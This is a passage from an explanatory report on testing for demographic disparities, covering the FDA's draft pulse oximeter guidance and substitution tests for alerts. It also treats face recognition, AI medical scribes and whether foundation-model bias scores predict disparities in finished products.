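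Lipnick and colleagues prefer an adaptive study, which starts with fewer people and adds more if the data are noisy. The FDA's draft allows this but is unclear about how small such a study may be. The confidence rule supports their argument, since a study that is too small will usually fail, which harms the manufacturer rather than the patient. There is still a good case for some minimum, because six people cannot represent the variety of fingers and circulation within a group, and they give a poor estimate of the standard error itself. According to Pologe and colleagues, the 2025 draft of the international standard calls for 24 people, with at least six in each of the darkest and lightest categories.

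The panel also worried about cost. Julian Goldman, an anesthesiologist, asked whether strict criteria would make cheap oximeters scarce in an emergency like the COVID-19 pandemic. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment to the FDA from the consumer group Public Citizen, addresses this type of concern by citing UCSF's tests of 33 oximeters priced from $10 to $5,999. Thirteen failed the 2013 accuracy standard, and price was not strongly correlated with accuracy, so an accurate oximeter need not be expensive to make. But Lipnick and colleagues worry about the cost of proving accuracy, which is hardest to bear for manufacturers that charge low prices.

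Another of their criticisms would be easy to address. Only the darkest Monk group has an ITA requirement, and it covers only half the group's members. A manufacturer could therefore meet every quota with 12.5% of its participants, or 19 people out of 150, having skin that is dark by an objective measure. A researcher makes the other assignments by eye, and manufacturers can oversee their own studies. Lipnick and colleagues recommend ITA cutoffs for all three groups.

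### Whether 1.5 points is strict enough

The FDA told the panel it had based the margins on clinical relevance and on what current technology can achieve. Ben Saville, a statistician on the panel, questioned the margins, and an FDA statistician acknowledged that they reflected the statistical power available with 24 participants. Lipnick and colleagues add that the supporting data came from only one or two oximeters. When the agency raised the sample to 150 participants, enough to test for smaller differences, it left the margins at 1.5 and 3.5.

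A difference within the margin can still matter to patients. In the earlier alert example, a bias of 1 point would raise the miss rate at a true saturation of 90% from 16% to 31%, so an oximeter could pass the FDA's test and still miss patients in one group at nearly twice the rate of the other.

EXAKT supports this concern. The 1.5-point margin is at the upper end of the differences Martin and colleagues measured, and those differences produced large gaps in missed cases. Even the device with the smallest difference, well inside the margin, had a miss rate more than twice as high on dark skin as on light skin. The patients were in intensive care, so a laboratory study might give different numbers, but the researchers reasonably suggest that regulators may need stricter criteria.

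The looser margin raises a similar problem in sleep medicine. Naresh Punjabi, a lung specialist on the panel, pointed out that doctors use a 3-point drop in saturation to help diagnose disordered breathing during sleep, and the FDA would allow a 3.5-point difference between skin tones.

It would be better to decide how large a difference in missed cases is acceptable, then use that to set the margin for bias. If no existing oximeter could meet that margin, the regulator might still allow sales, but doctors would know that the oximeters they were buying fell short. Under the FDA's draft, the label of a passing oximeter would say that the device performs comparably across skin tones. Abrams wants the label to give the average difference between very light and very dark skin, along with the numbers of people and readings used to calculate it.

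### Whether laboratory results predict the ward

Laboratory studies can find disparities. Martin and colleagues cite one that tested 11 fingertip oximeters on healthy volunteers with measured skin color. Five had an Arms above 3, and nine performed worse on the darkest skin. It is harder to tell whether an oximeter that passes in the laboratory will also perform equally on patients with different skin colors.

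Researchers often warm volunteers' hands to improve circulation and get a cleaner signal. Lipnick and colleagues cite data suggesting that warming could hide a disparity. This is plausible because, in earlier laboratory work, readings were worst when weak circulation and dark skin occurred together. The FDA would require manufacturers to disclose the range of pulse strengths in the study but would not ban warming.

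The draft also leaves a gap from 2013 open. The FDA still suggests using an electronic simulator to support a claim of accuracy in people with a weak pulse, despite its own warning about simulators. An FDA engineer told the panel that the agency had considered alternatives, such as cooling one side of the body, but that they were complex and nobody had validated them.

Tests on patients record few very low saturations, because doctors treat low oxygen as soon as they notice it. Even EXAKT recorded few. A laboratory can hold a volunteer at 75% saturation long enough to take several readings, but it can't easily reproduce sepsis, swollen fingers or drugs that narrow the blood vessels, so manufacturers need both kinds of evidence. Leaving some hands unwarmed in every skin-tone group would probably be the most useful change to the laboratory study.

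### Where the guidance stands

As of early December 2026, the guidance was still a draft, and comments had closed on March 10, 2025. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on an "Under Construction" list, the lowest of the device center's three priority tiers. Taylor reported that it moved up to the second tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. According to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*, the center aims to publish second-tier documents only "as resources permit". It generally aims to resolve 80% of drafts within three years after comments close and all of them within five, which would be March 2028 and March 2030 for this one.

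Even the final version would not be legally binding, and MedTech Dive notes that it would not cover wellness oximeters, including many sold in pharmacies. Manufacturers can use the protocol now, and Medtronic is already promoting a newly cleared system as more consistent across skin tones.

### A protocol for speech and language components

The oximeter study translates fairly directly to the symptom app's speech recognizer, and with more changes to its summarizer.

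| Part of the design | Oximeter | Speech recognizer | Summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held equal across groups | Range of SaO2 | Symptoms, phone and background noise | Medical facts in the message |
| Groups | Monk shade and ITA | First language, region and rated strength of accent | Dialect, and first or second language |
| Reference standard | Arterial blood | Typist who hears only the recording | List of facts written before the test |
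| Levels of difficulty | Saturation bands | Quiet room, busy street | Short message, long message |
| Counts as a failure | No reading | Empty transcript | Refusal or time-out |

Every speaker in the speech recognizer test should read the same sentences, so that differences in error rates cannot come from what people chose to say. The sentences should include drug names, numbers and negatives. But reading from a script makes the test easier than real use, because people speak more clearly and drop their usual grammar. Speakers should therefore also describe an assigned illness in their own words, over an ordinary phone. Each accent group needs a quota for strong accents. The recordings must be new, since the supplier may have trained the recognizer on any public collection.

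Word error rate can serve as the overall accuracy measure, as Arms does for oximeters. The margin between groups should apply to critical errors, the ones that matter most, such as a lost "not" or a wrong number. Suppose the practice will accept at most 5 extra urgent patients per 1,000 ranked too low in any group, and that a quarter of recordings with a critical error lead to too low a ranking. The margin for the share of recordings with a critical error is then 0.5% ÷ 0.25, or 2 percentage points.

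The number of speakers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of showing that one group is not worse than another by the full margin, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × variance per speaker ÷ (margin − true difference)²

If 6% of recordings contain a critical error, speakers' individual error rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and each speaker makes 20 recordings, the test needs about 170 speakers per group when there is no true difference between groups. It needs about 680 per group if the true difference is 1 point. With 40 recordings per speaker, the 170 falls to about 116. Extra recordings help more here than extra readings do for an oximeter, because a single recording gives little information about a speaker's error rate.

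A summarizer can take a stricter test that is impossible with an oximeter, because the same message can exist in two versions. Writers who use both dialects produce each story in standard English and in African American English, and other readers confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. Software that swaps a few words is a poor substitute, since it tends to produce sentences nobody would write. Testers then compare the summaries pair by pair. The standard error is

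SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

where n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the dialect version went wrong, and c is the number in which only the standard version did.

If the summarizer gets the start of the illness wrong in 28 dialect versions and 16 standard ones out of 400 pairs, with 8 pairs wrong in both, then b is 20 and c is 8. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 and an upper limit of 5.6, so the summarizer would fail a margin of 5 points. The 400 stories need to be different. Ten rewordings of each of 40 stories would be only a little more informative than 40 pairs, for the same reason that 40 readings from two volunteers are weak evidence about dark skin in general.

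Testers should run the summarizer with the app's own instructions and settings. The model may summarize the same message differently each time, so they should run each version of a message several times and average the results before comparing versions. That average would replace the right-or-wrong count in the formula, and testers would calculate the standard error from the spread of the paired differences.

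Before anyone sees a result, the testers should write down the component's version, the groups, the margins, the number of people and the rules for excluding data. They should also commit to reporting every attempt, because otherwise a supplier could repeat a study and show its customers only the passes. A component whose true disparity is exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one study, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten.

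## Testing the component inside the system by replacing its output

A component that fails when tested alone may do little harm inside a product, and several components may contribute to a disparity in the product's results. Auditors can estimate how much of the disparity comes from one component with a substitution test, in which they run the same cases through the product twice and change only that component's output.

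For the hospital alert in the earlier examples, the steps would be:

1. Log every SpO2 reading that the oximeter sends to the alert, along with the alert's other inputs, its settings and the version of each part.
2. Replay the logged cases without changing anything. The alerts should match the original ones. If they don't, either the log is incomplete or some part of the product behaves randomly, as language models often do, and the auditors will need to average several runs.
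3. Replace the SpO2 readings with reference values or readings from a better oximeter, and replay the cases with everything else fixed.
4. Calculate each group's miss rate in both replays, and see how much the difference between the groups has shrunk.
5. Repeat this for the other suspect components, alone and in combination.

### Dividing a disparity between two components

Suppose the alert fires when SpO2 is 92% or less or when the patient breathes too fast, and every patient's true saturation is 90%. The oximeter reads 2 points too high in group B, so the oximeter rule misses 16% of group A and 50% of group B. This time the breathing rule is also slightly unequal, missing 30% of group A and 36% of group B. If the two rules miss patients independently, the whole product misses 4.8% of group A and 18% of group B.

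| Replay | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Difference | Points closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 4.8% | 18.0% | 13.2 | – |
| Oximeter's bias removed | 4.8% | 5.7% | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| Breathing rule equalized | 4.8% | 15.0% | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| Both | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 13.2 |

(The last column comes from unrounded rates.) Together, the two single repairs seem to close 15.3 points, more than the whole disparity. The extra 2 points come from group B patients whom the product misses only because both rules are worse for their group. Either repair would catch these patients, so the sum counts them twice.

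The Shapley method, from game theory, deals with the overlap by averaging each repair's effect over every order in which the repairs could be made. Removing the oximeter's bias closes 12.3 points of the gap if it comes first and 10.2 if it comes second, an average of 11.3. Equalizing the breathing rule closes 3.0 points if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, an average of 2.0. Apart from rounding, these averages add up to the 13.2 points that the two repairs close together. The number of replays doubles with each added component, so a product with six components needs 64 to cover every combination of repaired and unrepaired parts.

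The Shapley shares help describe where a disparity comes from, but they can mislead someone deciding what to repair. A hospital that can afford only one repair should compare how much each would reduce the disparity on its own, 12.3 versus 3.0. If it has already decided to fix the breathing rule, a better oximeter would reduce the disparity by a further 10.2.

Replaying the same patients also makes the estimate more precise. With 100 true cases from group B, the 12.3-point effect has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the hospital instead used the old oximeter on 100 patients and an unbiased one on 100 others, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the hospital would need nearly twice as many patients to match the replay's precision.

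### Choosing the replacement value

Replacing SpO2 with the arterial value, SaO2, removes the oximeter's random error as well as its bias, and no hospital can buy an oximeter without random error. With the true value of 90%, the alert fires for everyone, so the difference between groups disappears and the breathing rule seems to contribute nothing. It is more realistic to subtract each group's bias and leave the random error in place. Better still, patients could wear a second oximeter at the same time, as they did in EXAKT, so that the replay uses readings from a device the hospital could buy.

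Auditors with few blood samples can run the test in reverse by adding the 2-point bias from the component-level test to group A's readings and counting how many more patients the product misses. Here, group A's miss rate rises from 4.8% to 15%. This 10.2-point increase is smaller than the 12.3-point drop from repairing group B's readings because the breathing rule works better in group A.

A replacement can also differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with accuracy. In the symptom app, a typist's transcript has punctuation that the speech recognizer may leave out, and the summarizer might do better for that reason alone, so the typed transcript should have the same format as the machine's. Blood samples pose a similar problem for an alert that looks for falling saturation over an hour, because drawing a straight line between two samples would leave out every short dip between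 them.

### Swapping cameras and matchers

In face recognition, testers can swap whole components, although they have no reference photograph to substitute. A typical product has a camera and a matcher, an algorithm that scores how similar two faces are. The user sees only whether the product accepts them. Since 2018, a test team for the US Department of Homeland Security has run trials that pair many cameras with many matchers.

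In the first trial, 333 volunteers used 11 commercial face cameras. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) describes running the resulting 3,324 images through five commercial matchers. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) summarize a separate analysis that used a single matcher. The matcher tended to give two photos of the same person a higher score when that person had lighter skin, and the size of this effect depended on the camera.

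Because the matcher was the same throughout, the variation must have come from the images. The matcher may still contribute to the disparity, because another one might work better on dark images. If a new camera reduces a disparity by 3 points with one matcher and not at all with another, the disparity depends on the combination of camera and matcher, and testers would have to divide it between them as in the alert example.

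Sirotin and Vemury then modeled scores from 148 camera-matcher combinations. The best model included skin lightness for 61% of combinations but race for only 6%, which supports grouping people by the suspected cause of the error. It included sex for 46%, with men scoring higher. That share fell by more than half when the team replaced older stored photos with ones taken the same day. This was a true substitution test, since the people, cameras and matchers stayed the same. The result suggests that much of the difference between men and women arose because women's appearance changed more between photos.

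Counting errors at each stage is easier than swapping parts, but the totals don't show how much each stage contributes to the disparity between groups. In a 2021 trial of five cameras and ten matchers, three-quarters of errors arose when the camera took the photo, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). The products correctly matched 93% of people with darker skin and 97% of those with lighter skin. The cameras did not necessarily cause most of that difference, because a camera that fails equally often for everyone adds errors without adding to the disparity. Auditors need the errors at each stage for each group. Sirotin (2022) reports that cameras more often failed to capture an image of people with darker skin, so they probably contributed to the difference.

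The following year's trial tested four cameras with ten matchers on 575 volunteers, according to MeriTalk. Only nine of the 40 combinations identified at least 95% of people in every skin-tone group. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) attributes the differences to trouble getting good photos of people with varying skin tones.

More recent trials cover products that compare a selfie with an identity card, which contain another hidden part that finds the face on the card and converts it into data for the matcher. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that 55% of errors arose at this step in a trial that collected selfies from 1,633 volunteers in 2023. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports results from early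 2026 in which all 16 products collected selfies without difficulty, but a couple of them failed to read the card more often for some demographic groups. A company that tested only its selfie camera and matcher would have missed this difference.

The 2023 trial also shows how swapping matchers can mislead testers when the matchers differ in strictness. Each supplier was supposed to set its matcher to accept one impostor in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, four of 14 systems accepted at least three times as many as expected, and five accepted a third as many or fewer. A lenient matcher rejects fewer genuine users in every group, which alone can make it appear to reduce a disparity. Testers should set every matcher to the same impostor acceptance rate before comparing groups.

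The component at fault may also depend on which type of error the testers count. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that poor photography can make a product reject genuine users more often in one group, while false matches can differ between groups even when the photos are good. A better camera might therefore fix the first problem but not the second.

*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) kept one matcher fixed and balanced the brightness of faces in police mug shots of Black and White women. In this dataset, the White women had lower scores for photos of the same person, and many of their photos were overexposed, which erases detail. The researchers measured the gap between the groups' scores relative to the spread within each group. Choosing pairs of photos with nearly equal brightness reduced the gap by up to 46.8%, and choosing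 them by the pattern of light across the face reduced it by up to 57.6%. But the researchers selected photos instead of relighting the same faces, so the chosen photos may have differed in other ways. For example, two photos with the same brightness might also have been taken closer together in time.

### A hidden oximeter in sleep apnea scores

Doctors diagnose sleep apnea from the number of breathing events an hour. Under the rule Medicare uses, weakened breathing counts as an event only if airflow falls by 30% and oxygen saturation drops by 4 points. The oximeter's readings therefore help determine which of these events are counted, but patients see only the total.

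Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, examined this filter in two groups of research volunteers. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), the share of airflow events that met the 4-point criterion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. They found no comparable difference when they used the heart's response to score severity. Suppose two patients each have 40 airflow events an hour, and 40% of the White patient's events qualify. The White patient scores 16. The Black patient, with 21% fewer qualifying events, scores 12.6, below the usual cutoff of 15 for moderate apnea.

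This resembles a substitution test, because the researchers scored the same nights with a different measurement. The result suggests that the difference comes from the oxygen criterion. But heart rate is not a reference standard for oxygen, so the result doesn't show whether the oximeter misreads the drops or the drops really are smaller.

Azarbarzin raised both possibilities in 2023, when presenting an earlier analysis of 1,955 people from one of the groups, according to MDedge's *Standard measure may underestimate OSA in Black patients*. For the same loss of airflow, the oximeter recorded a smaller loss of oxygen in Black participants, even after adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and time spent lying face up. This might have ordinary causes. *Combining Heart Rate Variability and Oximetry to Improve Apneic Event Screening* notes that some events are too short to lower oxygen and that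 people's hemoglobin can differ in how readily it releases oxygen. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* describes another sample, in which Black and White patients had similar rates of breathing events, but average saturation was 1.6 points higher in Black patients after adjustment. Either an oximeter that reads too high or a real difference in oxygen would produce that result.

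Another reason for caution is that the shortfall may be too large for the oximeter alone to explain. As with Samsung's watch, a constant bias would not affect the count of drops, so the oximeter would have to shrink them, as seemed to happen in the pigs that Putcha and colleagues studied. In the 2005 laboratory study by Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus, readings on dark skin were about 3 points higher than on light skin at saturations of 60 to 70%. If that difference was near zero at normal saturation, the oximeters shrank drops by roughly a tenth. Suppose that 40% of drops exceed 4 points and that drop sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small drops are common and large ones rare. Shrinking every drop by a tenth would then remove about 10% of qualifying events, while removing 20% would require shrinking them by about a fifth. On these rough assumptions, the oximeter explains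 about half of the shortfall, though the sleep studies may have used devices that performed better or worse.

The heart-rate score could also have a disparity of its own. For example, some blood pressure drugs weaken the heart's response, so if one group takes them more often, the score could hide a real difference in severity. In its favor, the heart-rate score was associated with cardiovascular events or death among Black participants in both groups of volunteers. The oxygen scores were not significantly associated with these outcomes, as one would expect if the oximeter added error to them. But a nonsignificant association may still be real, and a stronger analysis would test whether the two kinds of score differ in how well they predict outcomes.

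*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) found no racial disparity in 1,354 sleep studies at a Boston hospital. The researchers compared the 4-point rule with a looser one that accepts a 3-point drop or a brief arousal from sleep. If the oximeter were missing drops in Black patients, a larger share of them than of White patients should have qualified for a diagnosis only under the looser rule. The share was slightly smaller, at 10.3% of Black patients and 11.9% of White patients. The researchers suggest that the Black patients had more severe apnea, so they may have met the stricter rule despite any missed drops. Consistent with this, Black patients' average event count under the stricter rule was 79% of their average under the looser rule, compared with 73% for White patients. Both rules also depend partly on the same oximeter, so replacing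 one with the other is a weak test of it.

The oximeter probably causes some of the shortfall that Azarbarzin's team found, but these studies can't establish how much. Measuring skin color would help. If the shortfall grew with darker skin among Black participants of similar health, the oximeter would be the likely cause. A second oximeter that is less sensitive to skin color, worn on the same hand overnight, would test the component more directly.

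### Matched pairs when there is no right answer

A patient's story has no single correct urgency score, but testers can often agree that two versions of it deserve the same score. For the symptom app, they can reuse the paired dialect stories from the summarizer's test, this time as recordings. They run both versions of each story through the whole app and compare their positions on the nurse's list.

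Suppose that in 400 pairs, the dialect version ranks lower 30 times and higher 10 times, a net disadvantage of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.6. The testers then replace both machine transcripts with typed ones and replay the app. The dialect version ranks lower 14 times and higher 10 times, so the net disadvantage falls to 1 point, with a standard error of 1.2. The recognizer seems to cause most of the disparity, and any remainder comes from the summarizer or the urgency scorer.

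To test the summarizer, the testers need a separate summary of each version, written by a better summarizer or by doctors who don't know which version they are reading. Giving both versions the same summary wouldn't work. The summary is the scorer's only input, so the difference would disappear whichever earlier part had caused it.

Matched pairs can miss problems that affect both versions equally. If the app ranks a heart attack too low in both dialects, the pair shows no difference. Since the writers gave both versions the same facts, the test also cannot detect a disparity that arises because real patients in one group describe their symptoms less fully.

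### When a replay gives the wrong answer

A replay can mislead auditors if later parts of the product have adapted to the component's errors. The earlier model that learned a 94% threshold for group B misses 16% of patients in each group at a true saturation of 90%. If auditors remove the oximeter's bias and replay the cases, group B's miss rate falls to 2%, which creates a 14-point disparity. An auditor might conclude that the oximeter had been harmless.

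The solution is to run the replay twice, once with the model unchanged and once after retraining it on corrected readings. The first replay predicts what would happen on the day the supplier corrected the oximeter, and the second shows how well the product could work once its maker had adjusted it. The second replay should use patients who were not in the training data, or the model may look better than it is.

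How people respond to the product is harder to account for. If a corrected reading had set off an alert at 2 p.m., a nurse would probably have given the patient oxygen, and the low readings logged at 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. might never have happened. The replay counts them anyway. Each patient's replay is therefore reliable only up to the first alert that differs from the log. Auditors can still measure how much earlier that alert would have come in each group.

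Falsely high SpO2 readings may also cause missing data. If nurses count breaths only after seeing a worrying SpO2, patients with falsely high readings, who are mostly in group B, will have no recorded breathing rate. If auditors fill these gaps with normal values, the breathing rule will look worse in group B than it is. To prevent this, staff would have to count breaths for every patient during the test period.

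More alerts might also change how nurses respond to each one. The hospital can't measure that effect from logs, so it would have to run a live trial, using corrected readings on randomly chosen wards and comparing how soon patients in each group receive oxygen.

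## Whether a foundation model's disparities carry over to products built on it

A company that builds on somebody else's foundation model can often look up the model's scores on published tests of stereotypes or of accuracy across groups. If those scores predicted disparities in finished products, the company could use them to choose a model and do much less testing of its own. Dwork and Ilvento's theorems rule out any guarantee that the scores will predict a product's disparities, but they could still be a good guide in practice, depending on what they measure and how the product adapts the model.

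### Stereotype scores before and after fine-tuning

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether stereotypes in embeddings of single words carry over to products built on them. Their stereotype score compares how close male and female words are to words about topics such as careers and family. The researchers raised or lowered this score in hundreds of models by changing the training text or adjusting the finished embeddings. They then used the embeddings to build two kinds of product, one that worked out which person a pronoun refers to and one that detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

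The score was not a reliable guide to each product's disparity. In the pronoun task, the two were moderately correlated when the product used word2vec embeddings, but not when it used fastText. In English hate speech detection, the score's correlation with the gap between groups in the share of hateful tweets caught was positive when the researchers adjusted finished embeddings and negative when they changed the training text. Before any adjustment, the two types of embedding led to opposite disparities. With fastText, the detector's flags were right 10 percentage points more often for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while with word2vec they were right 4 points less often.

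The weak correlation between a model's stereotype scores and a product's disparities is partly due to testing the two on different words or sentences. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with stereotype scores based on words from each product's own test. The correlations became moderate to high in the pronoun task but remained weak or absent in hate speech detection. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took a score that had correlated strongly with product disparities and measured it on a different set of sentences, where it explained only 2.5% of the variation in those disparities. In the 2024 analysis, even pronoun systems built on embeddings with a stereotype score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

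In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) took RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks, and trained it to recognize 28 occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. They gave the original model a stereotype score for each occupation, based on how much more readily it linked the occupation with "she" than with "he". They then measured the fine-tuned classifier's disparity as its chance of correctly classifying a woman in that occupation divided by its chance for a man. The correlation between the two measures was 0.43, so the stereotype score gave some warning of the disparity.

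But changing the score hardly changed the disparity. After the researchers removed stereotypes from the model's embeddings, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one. The pattern across occupations was much the same even when they skipped pre-training and started from random weights. They argue that the score and the disparity move together because the pre-training text and the biographies contain the same culture's stereotypes, not because one causes the other.

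A regression gave good evidence that fine-tuning data predict the disparities better than the original model does. When the share of women in an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, women's relative chance of being classified correctly was 6.5% higher. A change in the original model's stereotype score as large as the one the researchers' repair made for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that chance. The regression is weaker evidence about how to fix the disparities, because balancing the number of men and women in each occupation's biographies also left them almost unchanged. Counting pronouns apparently captures only part of what the classifier learns from the biographies.

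### Products that leave the model unchanged

Many products now adapt a model only by giving it instructions, so there are no fine-tuning data to outweigh what it learned earlier. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on 3,160 sentences, each containing a pronoun and two occupations. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" rather than "she", first by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each completion, and then by asking it a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94.

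The high correlation is limited evidence of transfer because both tests used the same sentences and the same unchanged model. This is closer to asking one question in two formats than to comparing a model with a finished product. A high correlation also doesn't show whether the gap stayed the same size. If the instructions halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain multiple-choice prompt, while in Falcon 40B the gap barely changed, from 29.5% to 28.2%. A buyer who knew only the first figure for each model could not have predicted this difference.

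The size of the gap also depends on the task. Prompted Llama 3 70B had an average gap of 2.7% when grammar alone settled whom the pronoun meant, and 17.1% when the sentence was ambiguous. Stereotypes probably affect a product less if it gives its model clear evidence than if the model has to guess. On a separate set of questions, the correlations were also weaker for some characteristics, at 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. All four models are far less capable than those in current products.

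### Speech recognizers in medical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the medical note. The speech recognizers in these scribes are less accurate for some groups. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) found substantially higher error rates for Nigerian-accented medical speech. A commentary described in Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn* argues from similar evidence about Black patients that some groups' notes may be worse. This is plausible, but it assumes that the transcription errors remain in the note after the summarizer drafts it.

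*Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a substitution test that bears on this assumption. Actors with African accents recorded 20 simulated consultations. The speech recognizer Whisper had a word error rate of about 24% on these recordings, compared with 11% and 16% on two standard speech collections, though those contain different conversations. Nine language models then summarized each consultation twice, once from a typed transcript and once from Whisper's. Another model graded how well the summaries kept the medical facts.

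With Whisper's transcripts, the grades fell by an average of only about 2 points out of 100. The changes ranged from a fall of 7 points for one small model to a rise of 3 for another, which is probably noise in such a small sample. A tester who saw only the word error rate would have expected much more damage. But every speaker had an African accent, so the study can't show a disparity in the notes. The researchers would have to repeat both runs with other accents to measure one. If the grades for those speakers' notes fell by 1 point, for example, the recognizer would be adding a disparity of about 1 point.

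Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) compared accents at the system level in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*. They used mostly synthetic voices to read transcripts of five consultations in different accents, then counted the mistakes in one scribe's notes. The total did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.85) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). However, *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a report on the study, adds that the speech recognition component's transcripts of accented speech contained recurring errors, including lost word endings that affected negation.

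This does not establish that the scribe works equally well for everyone. The study used 70 consultations, about five for each accent in each role, which is far too few for the kind of equivalence test the FDA proposes for oximeters. The total also gives a minor omission the same weight as a missing "not". And synthetic voices reading a corrected script may be easier to transcribe than patients in pain.

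The same researchers found a much larger problem with speech impairments. The scribe transcribed the speech of people with cleft palate almost perfectly but did badly with phonological impairment, in which a speaker omits or swaps certain sounds. This was only a component-level test, because the recordings were not medical conversations and the scribe wrote no notes. A system-level test would probably find a disparity too, since a summarizer cannot recover a symptom if most of the words describing it are wrong.

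Later parts of a product can correct errors in a transcript if they have enough other information. In *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney, 2025), an AI agent conducted 40 telephone surveys. The word error rate was 9.6% for non-native English speakers and 6.4% for native speakers, yet the system recorded the non-native speakers' answers slightly more accurately. Every question had a numerical answer or a fixed list of choices, so if the answer to a question about sex was transcribed as "mail", the person almost certainly said "male". The study shows that a disparity can disappear in this way, but with only eight participants it can't show how often that happens.

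Open questions give the language model less help. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found that speech recognition errors reduced performance by a similar proportion in language models of different ability. A single wrong character could change the question entirely. A company that buys a better language model may therefore get better answers for everyone but still lose a similar proportion of performance to recognition errors. The study did not compare groups of speakers, but its result suggests that a group would get worse answers if the recognizer lost more information from its speech.

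Noise and invented text can matter as much as lost words. *Beyond WER* (2026) compares what a scribe does with clean and noisy versions of the same consultation. In one example, the patient mentions a dull ache in the ankle, and the noisy transcript adds a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug. A summarizer can copy these additions into a fluent note. Auditors could use the same paired design to compare accents and see which transcription errors change the note.

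The cause of a disparity in finished notes is hard to find without matched pairs of recordings. The Hospitalist reports a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and three people wrote notes on five acted cases. The AI scribes' notes scored lower overall, and TechTarget adds that the scribes were less consistent in cases with background noise, face masks or non-native speakers. But each case involved a different medical problem, so the effect of accent can't be separated from the effect of the medical content. Playing the same case in several accents would have allowed that.

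Some disparities start before speech recognition. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested AI scribes on simulated consultations in English and Spanish in which the interpreter made deliberate mistakes, and the scribes carried mistakes into the notes. A speech recognizer that transcribed the interpreter's words perfectly would pass its own test, but patients who need an interpreter could still get worse notes.

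### Models for chest X-rays

A medical imaging model can also serve many products. CheXzero learned to match chest X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports, so a hospital can use it to check for a disease without first training it on labeled examples of that disease. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang et al., 2024) tested CheXzero on patients from several countries, with board-certified radiologists for comparison, and found pronounced disparities across a range of diseases. A second model gave similar results.

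The test covered only the component, but its results should mostly carry over to a product that uses the model's answer directly, because there is no fine-tuning to change them, much as with prompting. A hospital would still need to measure what happens when a radiologist sees the answer. Some missed diagnoses may do no harm if the radiologist reads every image anyway, but if the model decides which images the radiologist reads first, a patient whose disease it missed will wait longer.

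Fine-tuning makes prediction harder for images as well. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied CLIP, a family of general models that match images with text. The researchers froze different versions of CLIP and trained the same kind of product on top of each, with the same data and settings. They ran 28 correlation studies, covering every combination of model score, product measure and personal characteristic. No measure gave a consistently strong correlation. This is a stricter test than Sivakumar's because the scores and the products involved different tasks, as they usually do when a company consults published results.

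### Hiring, legal aid and advice

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested both levels in eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. In the component-level test, each model had to divide 100 probability points among the types of school or university that a person with a given surname might have attended. The models gave high-status institutions between 6 and 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones.

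The second test used 192 invented profiles of people seeking jobs, university places, research fellowships or legal aid. Each model scored the same profile under different surnames. Despite the strong associations, five models scored elite and common surnames equally to within 0.1 standard deviations. One of the five was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the largest association (62 points). Only Llama 4 Maverick had a statistically detectable preference for elite names. That preference was small (0.095 standard deviations), and the model's association was just 7 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the gap in scores was 0.20.

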